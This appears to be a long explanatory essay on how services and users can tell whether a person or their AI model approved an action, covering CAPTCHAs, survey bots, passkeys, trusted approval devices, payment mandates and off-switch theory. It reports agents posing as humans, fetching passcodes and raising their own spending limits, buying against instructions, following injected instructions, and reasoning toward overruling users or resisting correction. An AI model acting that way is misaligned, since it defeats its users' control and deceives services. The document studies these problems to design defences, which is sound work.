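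A suspicious friend who writes "is that really you?" is doing a less formal check. In the largest test of text imitation, by Shi and colleagues, judges accepted the real person in 70.5% of chats and the best imitation in 44.4%. A friend's acceptance after a three-minute chat therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which makes it weaker evidence than one correct security answer when the possible impostor is an acquaintance.

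The friend can do better by asking about something the two of them did or said away from any device. A good user model may still suggest a plausible answer, but it is unlikely to produce the name of the dog they met on a walk in 2019. But the user may have forgotten the dog. An imitator would say "I don't remember", but on Schechter's figures a real person might also say it about one time in five. A sensible friend would ask a second question before drawing a conclusion, and would avoid anything they have ever discussed by text.

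### Puzzles that only people should be able to solve

Many websites ask visitors to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, from typing out distorted text to sliding a piece into a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles on uncluttered pages and 62% of the harder versions. Several models transcribed the distorted text perfectly.

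For eight of the ten kinds, Song and colleagues also checked whether the agent reached the answer by a plausible series of actions, such as dragging the piece continuously into place. With this check, Opus's success rate fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. If people solved every puzzle, a solution would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.1 against Opus on the uncluttered pages and 2.2 against Gemini with the extra check. Developers have since released stronger models, so both ratios may now be lower.

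Even a puzzle that no software could solve would, like a liveness check, fail to distinguish the user from a flatmate. A correct answer may not even show that a person is carrying out the task. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that many agents are designed to hand control to a human when they meet a CAPTCHA and take it back afterwards. The website then has good evidence that a human was briefly present, but no evidence about who filled in the rest of the form.

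### Survey answers

Online surveys face this problem at a larger scale than most services. Researchers usually pay participants a small fee, never meet them, and assume that each answer is a person's own opinion. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent to test that assumption. It answered as a person with an invented age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers, and typed one key at a time with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless participants and simple bots. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human.

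Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a commercial platform, which checks identities and devices and follows each account over time. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another has advised it, but the objection is reasonable. In terms of Bayes' rule, Westwood's result concerns the likelihood ratio of a coherent answer, while Rothschild and colleagues mainly dispute the prior odds. A response that an AI could easily have given may still be very likely to come from a human if few AIs are taking part.

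Those odds differ greatly between platforms. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and kept the five that caught AI agents without catching many humans. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% for participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI, mainly because those participants had copied questions and pasted in long answers. Neither team could confirm who had answered. Respondents who look like bots can be people abroad with little English who fill in surveys for money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's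 *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

Some of the signs that exposed AI answers were strong. When Xu and Malkin asked whom participants would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Scientists were about 53 times as common among the suspected AI answers, but this ratio is very imprecise because it depends on a single person. The sign works because a model with no information about the participant gives its own usual answer. Many of the human participants named their own relatives, and an assistant with enough information about its user could likewise name a dead grandmother whom the user missed.

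In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested imitations of particular people. They took three surveys from before language models were widely available and had a model describe each respondent's style, mood, interests and usual answer length. An agent then completed the same survey using this description. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing detectors of AI text had scored between 0.79 and 0.93 on answers written from the question alone. On the imitations, the best detector for each setting averaged 0.61.

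Looking at each person's answers as a set raised the average to 0.75. The agents' answers varied less in length than people's and were rarely only a word or two long. The agents also filled in too many optional boxes (ten in one survey, where people typically filled in two). The new method caught 27.7% of the imitations at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of humans. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 5.5 in favour of AI, but a pass has a ratio of only 1.3 in favour of a human (0.95 / 0.723). Such a detector can help find some imitations, but passing it is only weak evidence that a person wrote the answers.

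Combining different checks works better than relying on one, at least against agents that haven't been told what to expect. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) reports on nine agents that took a survey with many hidden tests. Every agent failed at least one test, but no single test reliably caught them all. The agents' free-text answers differed from human ones far more than their timing or ratings did. However, these agents had only an age and a gender to imitate.

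Zhang's five tests caught every agent that worked alone without knowing the tests. They never caught an agent whose designer knew all five and could practise on the survey, though the designer did not try to defeat the fifth, Google's reCAPTCHA, to avoid violating the terms and conditions of web browsers. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to earn a $1 fee. That time and expense may protect surveys, but they would hardly deter a thief trying to empty a bank account.

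A personal assistant that answers surveys through its user's own account and computer also avoids the main obstacle that Rothschild and colleagues describe, because it uses a real identity with years of ordinary behaviour. The assistant may refuse to take part, since Xu and Malkin found that browser agents from several companies often refused surveys that were not meant for AI. But Westwood got AI to take part with only a general instruction to answer like a human, and a user who wanted the survey fee could give the same instruction.

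### A click on "approve"

When an assistant asks permission to send a payment, the user may respond with only a click. Suppose the user approves 95% of such requests, and an assistant acting without authority would always click "approve" if it could. If the assistant can operate the screen that shows the button, an approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 (95% if the user responded, divided by 100% if the assistant did), so it is no evidence that the user was there.

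An assistant that had met its user that morning could click the button as easily as one that had known them for years, so the user model is irrelevant here. But if only the user can reach the button, a click is good evidence that it came from the user, even though anyone could have predicted it. The second premise is therefore incomplete, because an imitator can produce the right response either by predicting it or by gaining access to whatever produces it.

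### Hard to predict and out of reach

Some responses cannot be predicted from knowledge of a person. A phone or security key can hold a long random number, called a cryptographic key, that identifies its owner's account. At each login, the service sends a new random challenge, the device signs it with the key, and the service checks the signature. Because the key is random, even ten years of the user's diaries would not help anyone guess it. NIST's guidelines permit such keys at every security level, and also permit passwords and one-time codes at the lowest level. They do not include security questions among the permitted methods.

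In NIST's terms, a successful login proves that someone controls a device or secret linked to the account. An assistant that runs on the user's phone may control that device or secret too. It can read a one-time code that arrives by text message, or prompt the phone to sign the login challenge. NIST's highest level requires a key that can never leave the device, which stops a thief from copying it. But software on the device doesn't need to copy the key if it can get the device to use it. The highest level therefore also requires a sign that the user intends to log in, although a tap on a screen that the assistant controls would be weak evidence of that.

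Let *g* be the chance of guessing a response and *a* the chance that the imitator has access and does not need to guess. The probability that the imitator gives the right response is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)*g*

For a random six-digit code, *g* is one in a million. If the user always enters the code correctly and the imitator has no access, the likelihood ratio is a million. If there is a 1% chance that the imitator can read the user's messages, the ratio falls to about 100. A longer code would barely raise the ratio, because nearly all of the risk comes from access. In the opinion questions, nearly all of the risk came from *g*, because the imitator had to predict the answers.

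Whether a response is hard to predict and whether it is out of reach are thus separate matters. For an assistant that can read its user's messages and operate their phone, common checks compare as follows:

| Response | Hard to predict? | Out of the assistant's reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's maiden name | No | No |
| Click on "approve" on the phone | No | No |
| One-time code sent by text message | Yes | No |
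| Signature from a key that the phone uses without asking | Yes | No |
| Press of a button on a separate device | No | Yes |
| Signature from a separate security key that requires a touch | Yes | Yes |

The button needs its own protection, such as a secure connection to the service, or an assistant could send a false message that the user had pressed it. This is one reason to combine a physical action with a cryptographic key. The key makes the message hard to forge, and requiring the action keeps software from using the key alone. Neither establishes who pressed the button, and a user who wants the assistant to pass as them can press it whenever the assistant asks.

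## Ways to keep the user's approval out of the assistant's reach

A security key that signs only when someone touches it gives a response that an assistant can neither predict nor produce alone. But the touch does not show what the person agreed to. If an assistant asks its user to approve a £40 payment to a plumber, the bank needs to know that the user was present, saw the payment the bank is about to make, and agreed to only that payment. An assistant that controls the screen could show the £40 payment while the bank prepares to send £4,000 to someone else.

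### A passkey login, step by step

A passkey replaces a password with a cryptographic key that a phone, laptop or security key holds for its owner. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, summarises WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys. A login works roughly like this:

1. When the user creates the passkey, the device generates a pair of keys for that one website. It keeps the private key, often in secure hardware, and gives the website the public one.
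2. At each login, the website sends a random challenge.
3. The browser adds the address of the site it is connected to.
4. The device waits for a gesture, such as a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN.
5. It signs the challenge together with the site's identity, a counter, and a note of whether it registered a touch or also verified the user.
6. The website checks the signature with the public key.

Because the browser supplies the address, a fake banking site cannot get a signature that works at the real bank, even if it fools the user.

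However, an assistant that operates the browser can keep acting in the session after the user logs in. The bank could require a new touch or fingerprint on the security key before every payment, but most keys have no screen, so the user has to read the request on the computer. If the assistant controls the computer, the touch approves whatever challenge the assistant passed to the key, even if the screen showed a different one. A fingerprint is better evidence than a touch of who approved the payment, but it isn't evidence of what that person saw on the screen.

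### What a trusted device has to do

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) describes what would close this gap. The title stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning human approval that an agent cannot take over. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the agent fully controls the user's computer and every message between user and service passes through it. It also reports that most of the leading models tested sometimes fetched a passcode from the user's inbox and raised their own spending limit.

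The paper's first result is that no approval procedure can be secure if the user has only a computer the agent controls. The agent sees everything that reaches the user, so it can work out what the user would send to approve a request and send that itself. It doesn't need a model of the user, because the procedure specifies the reply.

The user therefore needs something outside the agent's control, such as a separate device or a visit to a bank branch. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a trusted device works only if it meets two conditions:

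- It can show the user something the agent cannot read, or receive something from the user that the agent cannot forge.
- It can receive something from the service that the agent cannot read, or send the service something that the agent cannot forge.

A device could meet the first condition by displaying the payment with a one-time code for the user to type into the computer, or by having a button below a screen that the agent cannot alter. The second condition usually requires attestation, a signed statement that the key was created inside a genuine device. The signature can be traced to the device's manufacturer or the maker of its operating system. Without attestation, the agent could enrol its own key and pose as the user's device.

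A design is "weak" if it works only for a user who does not try to hand approval to the agent, and "strong" if it works even for one who does. The difference depends on whether the user can extract the key. Breckenridge and colleagues classify common devices as follows:

| Device or method | Display the agent cannot fake | Input that software cannot operate | Attested key | Key the user cannot extract | Result |
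|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger Nano X, a hardware wallet for cryptocurrency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| The same wallet, with a key derived from the owner's recovery phrase | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
| FIDO2 security key | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| App that asks the user to approve a login | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Neither |
| One-time code from an app, text message or email | No | No | No | No | Neither |
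| Countersign, the researchers' phone app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |

The wallet's result describes what its hardware can support, and it would need a purpose-built app.

Countersign shows the user the request on a phone and asks for a fingerprint or face scan. The phone then signs the exact text of the request with a key in its secure hardware. If the request is to pay a plumber £40, the signature can't be used for any other payment. An assistant running as an ordinary app on the same phone may be able to read the request, but it can't supply the fingerprint, because the sensor sends its data directly to the secure hardware.

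Countersign relies on the phone's operating system to display the right text. An assistant that had broken into the operating system could show the user one payment and collect a genuine fingerprint for another. On Android, the service can request a fresh check of the phone with each approval, although this may miss a break-in that happened after the phone last started. Apple gives services no way to verify that an iPhone's operating system is intact. Android once had a feature in which secure hardware drew the prompt instead of the operating system, but Google deprecated it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain.

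Countersign has a working prototype, with about 800 lines of core code for the service and 150 for each phone app. The security proofs assume ideal cryptography and a service that carries out exactly what the user approved. The researchers did not study whether users read the requests. Users must scan their fingerprint or face for every approval, and losing a phone causes them more trouble. The prototype has no way to recover a key, and falling back on a code sent by text message would give the agent a way to approve requests itself.

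### Whether users should be able to hand over approval

Strong designs try to stop users from giving the assistant the means to approve, partly to preserve accountability. If users can hand over their keys, a service cannot tell whether the assistant stole an approval or the user allowed it, and a user could blame the assistant for a purchase they regret. Laws that require human oversight of AI, such as the EU's AI Act, would also achieve little if the human could hand that oversight to the AI. A key that nobody can extract also protects users who never meant to delegate approval, because an assistant might otherwise talk them into revealing a recovery phrase.

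On the other hand, people have good reasons to let others act for them. Someone whose disability makes a phone hard to use may want an assistant because it can handle approval prompts. If only the user's own grocery money is at stake, a shop has little obvious reason to require a fingerprint for every order. A strong approval system could also harm an honest user whose phone was compromised, because the signature would count as evidence that they had approved.

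Strong approval therefore seems most justified when other people rely on a human having made the decision, or when the request would widen the assistant's own powers. For routine errands, a service would do better to let users delegate openly, so they have less reason to defeat the check. No design can stop every evasion. Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that a user could approve without looking, give the phone to someone else, or build a machine to press the button.

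### Approving limits in advance

A mandate is one such open way to delegate. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates for purchases. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops passkey standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate, which shows the merchant what the assistant may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which shows the companies handling the payment what the assistant may spend.

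If the user is present, the merchant signs the final contents of the basket. A "trusted surface" (a screen run by ordinary software without a language model) shows the contents to the user. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface produces signed mandates tied to that basket. If the price or contents change afterwards, the mandates no longer match the basket.

If the user will be away, they instead approve a mandate that sets limits and names the assistant's own key. When the assistant finds something suitable, it signs a second mandate for that basket, and the merchant and payment companies check that it falls within the limits. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the assistant may buy one pair of gold trainers in a given size, from one named merchant, for up to $200. The permission expires after an hour. A mandate can also cover repeated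 payments, such as one a month for up to twelve months, with a total budget.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked assistant could still choose the worst product the mandate allows, but the mandate's limits cap the loss. It could exceed that cap by using the same mandate for two baskets, so AP2 requires the assistant's ordinary software to prevent reuse and allows payment companies to reject duplicates.

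The weakest point is the trusted surface. It can be part of the assistant's own app, and the assistant's provider may sign mandates with its own key instead of the user's. The merchant must then rely on the provider's claim that the user agreed. This arrangement can contain a hijacked model if the provider keeps the model away from the key, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest provider. If the surface runs on a computer that the agent fully controls, it also fails Breckenridge and colleagues' test. AP2 also allows a separate wallet or banking app to act as the surface and sign with the user's own credential, which is safer.

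The assistant also writes the mandate that the user approves. A user may say "something like my old trainers, not too expensive", and the assistant turns this into a list of products and a maximum price. The surface can display that price accurately, but the user still has to notice if it is too high.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a further gap. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a valid order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects them. AP2 supplies some of the missing links, since a merchant that required a mandate would have found none for this purchase. It does not settle who bears the loss or how long each company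 must keep its evidence.

AP2 has a published specification and working sample code, which uses mock payment services. The user has to confirm each purchase or set of limits once and keep track of the mandates still in force. The documentation recommends short expiry times and notifications for this reason.

### Credentials that identify the assistant

A mandate is easier to enforce if the service can tell the assistant from its user. It often can't at present, so South recommends credentials that name both. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys, which can't identify the agent that acted.

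Agent Authenticator, Ganesan's design, gives the assistant something like its own passkeys. A separate program holds the keys, so the language model never has access to them. When the assistant registers with a service, this program creates a key for that assistant and service and shows the user a draft mandate in plain language. The mandate lists what the assistant may do, which actions need fresh approval, and when the permission expires. The user signs it with an ordinary passkey, and the challenge is a hash of the mandate, a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text does. The service stores the assistant's key separately from the user's login and can cancel it without locking the user out.

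Each later request carries a mark showing either that it falls within the mandate or that a human approved that specific action. When an action needs approval, the program sends a summary to the user's device, and the passkey signs a hash of the action, the service's address and the service's latest challenge, so nobody can reuse the signature for another action. A bank could use such requests to identify which customer sent the assistant, which it cannot do from clicks and timing.

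The design assumes that no attacker has administrator rights on the user's computer, but Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the agent controls it completely. This matters because an ordinary passkey signs a hash without showing the text behind it. If the summary appears on the assistant's computer, a program that can alter the screen could obtain a real signature for an action other than the one shown. Sending the summary to a phone removes much of this risk if the assistant does not also control the phone.

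Ganesan has not built the full system or tested it with users. Users would need to sign a mandate for each service and answer prompts for risky actions, but could keep the passkeys they already have. The design would not stop users from letting the assistant pass as them, since they could still give it their own login.

### How carefully people read approval requests

Even a signature over the exact action may not reflect an informed decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file named report.csv and then ask permission to send it to the auditor. A trustworthy display would show the correct file and recipient, but the user would have no way of knowing what the file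 contains.

The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
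| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers were only 1.7 times as likely to approve a legitimate request as an unsafe one when they saw the short description, and 3.6 times as likely when they saw the best display. It seems clear that more information helps, though the best display's advantage over the full log could be due to chance. Real users may well do worse than these volunteers. The volunteers knew they were there to review requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas someone who has approved two hundred harmless requests in a row has much less reason to read the next one.

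Frequent requests for approval also lead people to stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without review, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or short of time they are.

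This is a particular problem for an assistant that predicts its user well, because the user will want to approve most of its requests and so learns that reading them is a waste of time. The assistant may also know when the user is in a hurry and which reasons the user finds convincing. If it writes the explanation for a request, it could persuade the user to give an approval that looks fully informed. None of the three designs can detect this, because they verify the action and the gesture but not the user's reasons for approving.

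Standing rules should reduce the number of prompts, but they help only if people use them to make decisions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action individually, some left the review to a model, and some set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

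The people with rules saw 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of overreach they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than among people who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. A mandate with a firm $200 limit avoids this problem because the user gets no prompt to approve when the assistant tries to spend $300, unless the service then asks for a new mandate.

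South recommends asking the user only about unusual or risky actions and letting software enforce limits on the rest. Results from Hossain and colleagues give this some support. They built a monitor that traces where a file's contents came from, and it caught 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. This blocking doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but someone still has to state correctly what the assistant must not do.

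### Proof of personhood and its costs

Some services try to verify human approval by asking for proof of personhood, a credential that shows its holder is a real and unique person. World, the best-known provider, issues the credential after a biometric scan or a check of a national identity document, and offers software that requires it before an agent can act. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that the World app shows the user a description written by the agent, and that the resulting proof is not tied to that description. The proof is therefore good evidence that a human agreed to something, but poor evidence of what it was.

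Critics may fairly object that such checks reduce privacy and exclude people. If every approval required proof of personhood, people would have to submit biometric scans or identity documents to a registry before they could use an assistant, which might make it easier to link their activities. People without the right documents would be excluded. In October 2026, World's document check was open to users from only 17 countries.

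Approving a payment requires much less than proof of personhood. The identity project World needs a single global registry because it aims to give each person only one credential. A bank already knows its customer and only has to recognise the device the customer enrolled. Passkeys use a different key for each website, so two websites cannot match a person by comparing keys.

This answers the objection to a global registry, but not all concerns about privacy and access. Ganesan notes that attestation can let services recognise the same hardware in different places, and leaves a full solution to future work. Countersign also requires a suitable phone and depends on Google or Apple to vouch for it. Banks can issue separate approval devices to customers without such a phone, as some already do, or let them confirm important changes at a branch. Both options would be slower and cost more, but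 neither requires customers to join a global registry.

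## Whether an assistant that can predict the answer still needs to ask

A security key or a trusted phone can prove that an approval came from the user, but not that the assistant needed to ask for it. If the assistant already knows that its user wants the plumber paid, asking takes up the user's time and the assistant seems to learn nothing from the answer. The answer also gives the assistant authority to act, and whether a correct guess can give it the same authority is a separate question. But one can calculate the value of an answer as information about what the user wants.

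### The value of asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would let a person switch it off. Its model also describes an assistant deciding whether to ask permission. The assistant can act, do nothing, or propose the action and let the user decide. The action is worth *U* to the user, and doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant wants whatever is best for the user, but it can only assign probabilities to the possible values of *U*.

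If the assistant acts, the user gets E[*U*], the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. Without asking, then, the best the assistant can do is the larger of E[*U*] and 0. If it asks, and the user answers correctly, the action goes ahead only when *U* is positive. The user then gets *U* or 0, whichever is larger, so:

value of asking = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This can't be negative, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least *U* and at least 0, so its average is at least E[*U*] and at least 0.

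If an assistant would act without asking, the value of asking is the average loss from unwanted actions that the user would stop. If it would do nothing without asking, the value is the average benefit of wanted actions that it would miss. Both values shrink to zero as the assistant becomes certain whether the user wants the action, even if it doesn't know how much. For example, an assistant that can't tell whether a concert is worth 5 or 50 more to its user than the ticket price has nothing to gain from asking, because it should buy the ticket either way.

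Suppose an assistant can buy a non-refundable train ticket, worth +10 if the user wants it and −20 if not, and it thinks the user wants the ticket with probability *p*. Buying without asking has an expected value of 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above two thirds. Asking first has an expected value of 10*p*, because the user will turn down a ticket they don't want. When *p* is above two thirds, asking is therefore worth 20(1 − *p*) more than buying without asking.

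| Probability that the user wants the ticket | Buy | Do nothing | Ask | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −19.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | −5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 7.0 | 0 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

The original model assigns no penalty to interrupting the user. With a penalty of 0.5 per interruption, the assistant should ask when the probability that the user would approve is between 0.05 and 0.975. It should therefore ask at 0.9 but act without asking at 0.99. Below 0.05, it should drop the idea without asking.

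Better prediction thus reduces the need to ask, but the stakes matter as much as the accuracy. If an unwanted ticket cost the user 200 instead of 20, asking would be worth 2.0 even at 99% confidence. An assistant that predicts well enough to buy train tickets without asking may still need to ask before paying a house deposit.

### Misplaced confidence and mistaken answers

The calculation uses the assistant's own probabilities, so it works only if they are calibrated, meaning that the user wants nine in ten of the things the assistant is 90% sure they want. If an assistant is 99% sure when it should be 90% sure, it will skip a question worth 2.0 to avoid an interruption that subtracts 0.5, leaving the user 1.5 worse off on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

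A confidence score may rank predictions well without giving the probability that each one is right. LongNAP, the system that predicts what people will do on their phones, was right only about a quarter of the time in its most confident tenth of cases. Calibration on average isn't enough either, because the assistant skips the question only when its confidence is highest, and it will be overconfident in many of those cases, particularly when a new request resembles familiar ones.

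The formula also assumes that the user answers correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a few mistakes by an adult can change the result. An assistant named Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and +90 to her, with every value equally likely, so he is 90% sure that she wants it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If Alice gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking, because a mistaken "no" loses her 45 on average.

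Rob might also ask Alice and then ignore her answer. With an error rate of 2%, a "no" from her means there is an 84% chance that she doesn't want the hotel. But she would lose only 5 on average from the booking if she doesn't want it and gain 45 if she does. Rob therefore calculates that booking is still worth about 2.8, so he has no reason to obey her even though her answer is informative.

Rob may be right to overrule Alice, since a good assistant acts on the evidence. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that when people make mistakes, a robot that acts on its estimate of what they want can serve them better than one that obeys every order. But it also finds that a robot obeys less than it should if its model omits something the person cares about. Suppose Alice wants a shabby hotel because it is next to the hospital where her father is. If Rob's model covers only price and comfort,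 Rob will mistake her choice for an error. Neth raises a similar problem. Overruling Alice is reasonable if Rob's beliefs about her are reasonable, but letting her decide was meant to protect her when they aren't.

People's mistakes can also make asking not worthwhile in the train ticket example. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the best display approved 85.8% of legitimate requests and 24.2% of unsafe ones. If the user were no more accurate about tickets, an assistant with 90% confidence would gain only 0.24 by asking, too little to justify the interruption. Most people know whether they want a train ticket much better than those volunteers could judge the contents of a file. But for technical requests, the calculation could lead an assistant to stop asking a user who reviews requests badly, even though a clearer display would have made asking worthwhile.

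### Changed minds and divided loyalties

In the model, the user has one fixed *U*, but preferences change. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues repeated only 79.5% of their survey answers two weeks later. If a user declines dinner on Monday and accepts it on Thursday, one answer may have been a slip, or the user may feel more sociable by then. An assistant that treats the difference as noise will average the two answers, and may override what the user wants now with what they usually want.

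Asking can change what the user wants. Neth notes that proposing the hotel may alter Alice's preferences, and that an assistant might then have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes that a question reveals *U* without changing it.

Finally, the assistant has to share the user's goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists among the premises of the approach that the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. Suppose instead that an assistant serves its provider, which earns a commission of 1 on every ticket, wanted or not. Buying without asking earns 1, while asking a user who says yes nine times in ten earns 0.9 on average. Asking therefore has negative value for the provider, however uncertain the assistant is about the user. More accurate prediction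 doesn't help, and could make things worse by letting the assistant identify the unwanted purchases that the user won't bother to return.

### What the user knows and the assistant doesn't

Even if an assistant and its user have the same goals and neither makes mistakes, asking is useful only if the user knows something the assistant doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that an assistant with all the user's relevant information loses nothing by never asking, even if neither knows everything that matters. If the user instead has all the assistant's information, the assistant can always leave the decision to the user without losing anything.

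In most real cases, each knows something the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant with a piece of code for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits:

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Older system | +3 | −5 |
| Newer system | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has, the user should approve only on the newer system, for an average of 1. The assistant does better to run older code without asking and ask only about newer code, which averages 1.75. But if it could tell the user which code it has, the user could approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of 2. An uninformative request may be worse than none, so it makes sense to try improving the request before giving up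 on asking. However, Garber and colleagues construct cases in which a better-informed user gives the assistant reason to ask less.

### Fully updated deference

A long-running assistant can learn what its user wants without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the user's decision is the only source of information about *U*. If there are other sources, they write, a machine might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

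Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has developed this into an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference, which Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains along with an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the creators of the off-switch game. The argument runs roughly as follows:

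1. The assistant defers because the user's decision contains information about what the user wants.
2. The assistant can get this information by observing the user and asking questions, without giving up control.
3. Once it has learned all it can, the user's decision tells it nothing new.
4. It then has no reason to defer, even if what it has learned is wrong.

An assistant that foresees the last stage may also resist correction now, so that it can act on its completed model later.

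Russell replies that the argument depends on the assistant being completely certain of something badly wrong. That could happen only if its designers had given the true preferences a probability of zero from the start. An assistant with broader initial beliefs would remain uncertain, act cautiously and ask. Russell adds that an assistant whose final model was only 0.1% off would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky answers that the assistant will stop asking once it no longer expects further evidence to resolve its remaining doubts, even if it isn't certain. He expects any learning rule that people currently know how to write to learn preferences far from what people value.

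Much therefore depends on whether an assistant can end up with a wrong model that further evidence won't correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a simple example in which a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, depending on the user's preferences, and a safe one is worth 1. In one version of the assistant, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the assistant values the risky action at 2 or 54. It can learn which preferences the user has, but it has no uncertainty about how those preferences determine the action's value, so it will choose the risky action in both cases, even if the user tells it to stop.

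Carey's first remedy is to hard-code the assistant to stop on command, whatever it believes. This prevents the loss of 50, unless the assistant can avoid the point where the user could give the command. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) suggests a less mechanical alternative, in which the assistant has conditional preferences. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. An assistant with similar preferences could stop because its user asked, without inferring anything new from the request. Thorstad also warns that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem considerably reduce a system's performance.

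As the objection says, information alone seems to be an unreliable reason for a personal assistant to keep asking. Russell's reply is strongest for small matters, where a slightly wrong model of the user does little harm and the user can complain afterwards. It is weaker for irreversible actions, since the user may discover the model's flaw only after losing something. A fixed rule to ask before such actions doesn't depend on how much the assistant expects to learn.

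### Guesses that become evidence

A user model can also go wrong because of how the assistant keeps its records. Suppose the assistant follows a common rule of thumb and estimates *p*, the probability of another approval, as (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) after *n* approvals and no refusals. After 39 approvals, its estimate is 40/41, or 97.6%. Asking about a train ticket stops being worth the interruption at 97.5%, so the assistant starts buying tickets without asking.

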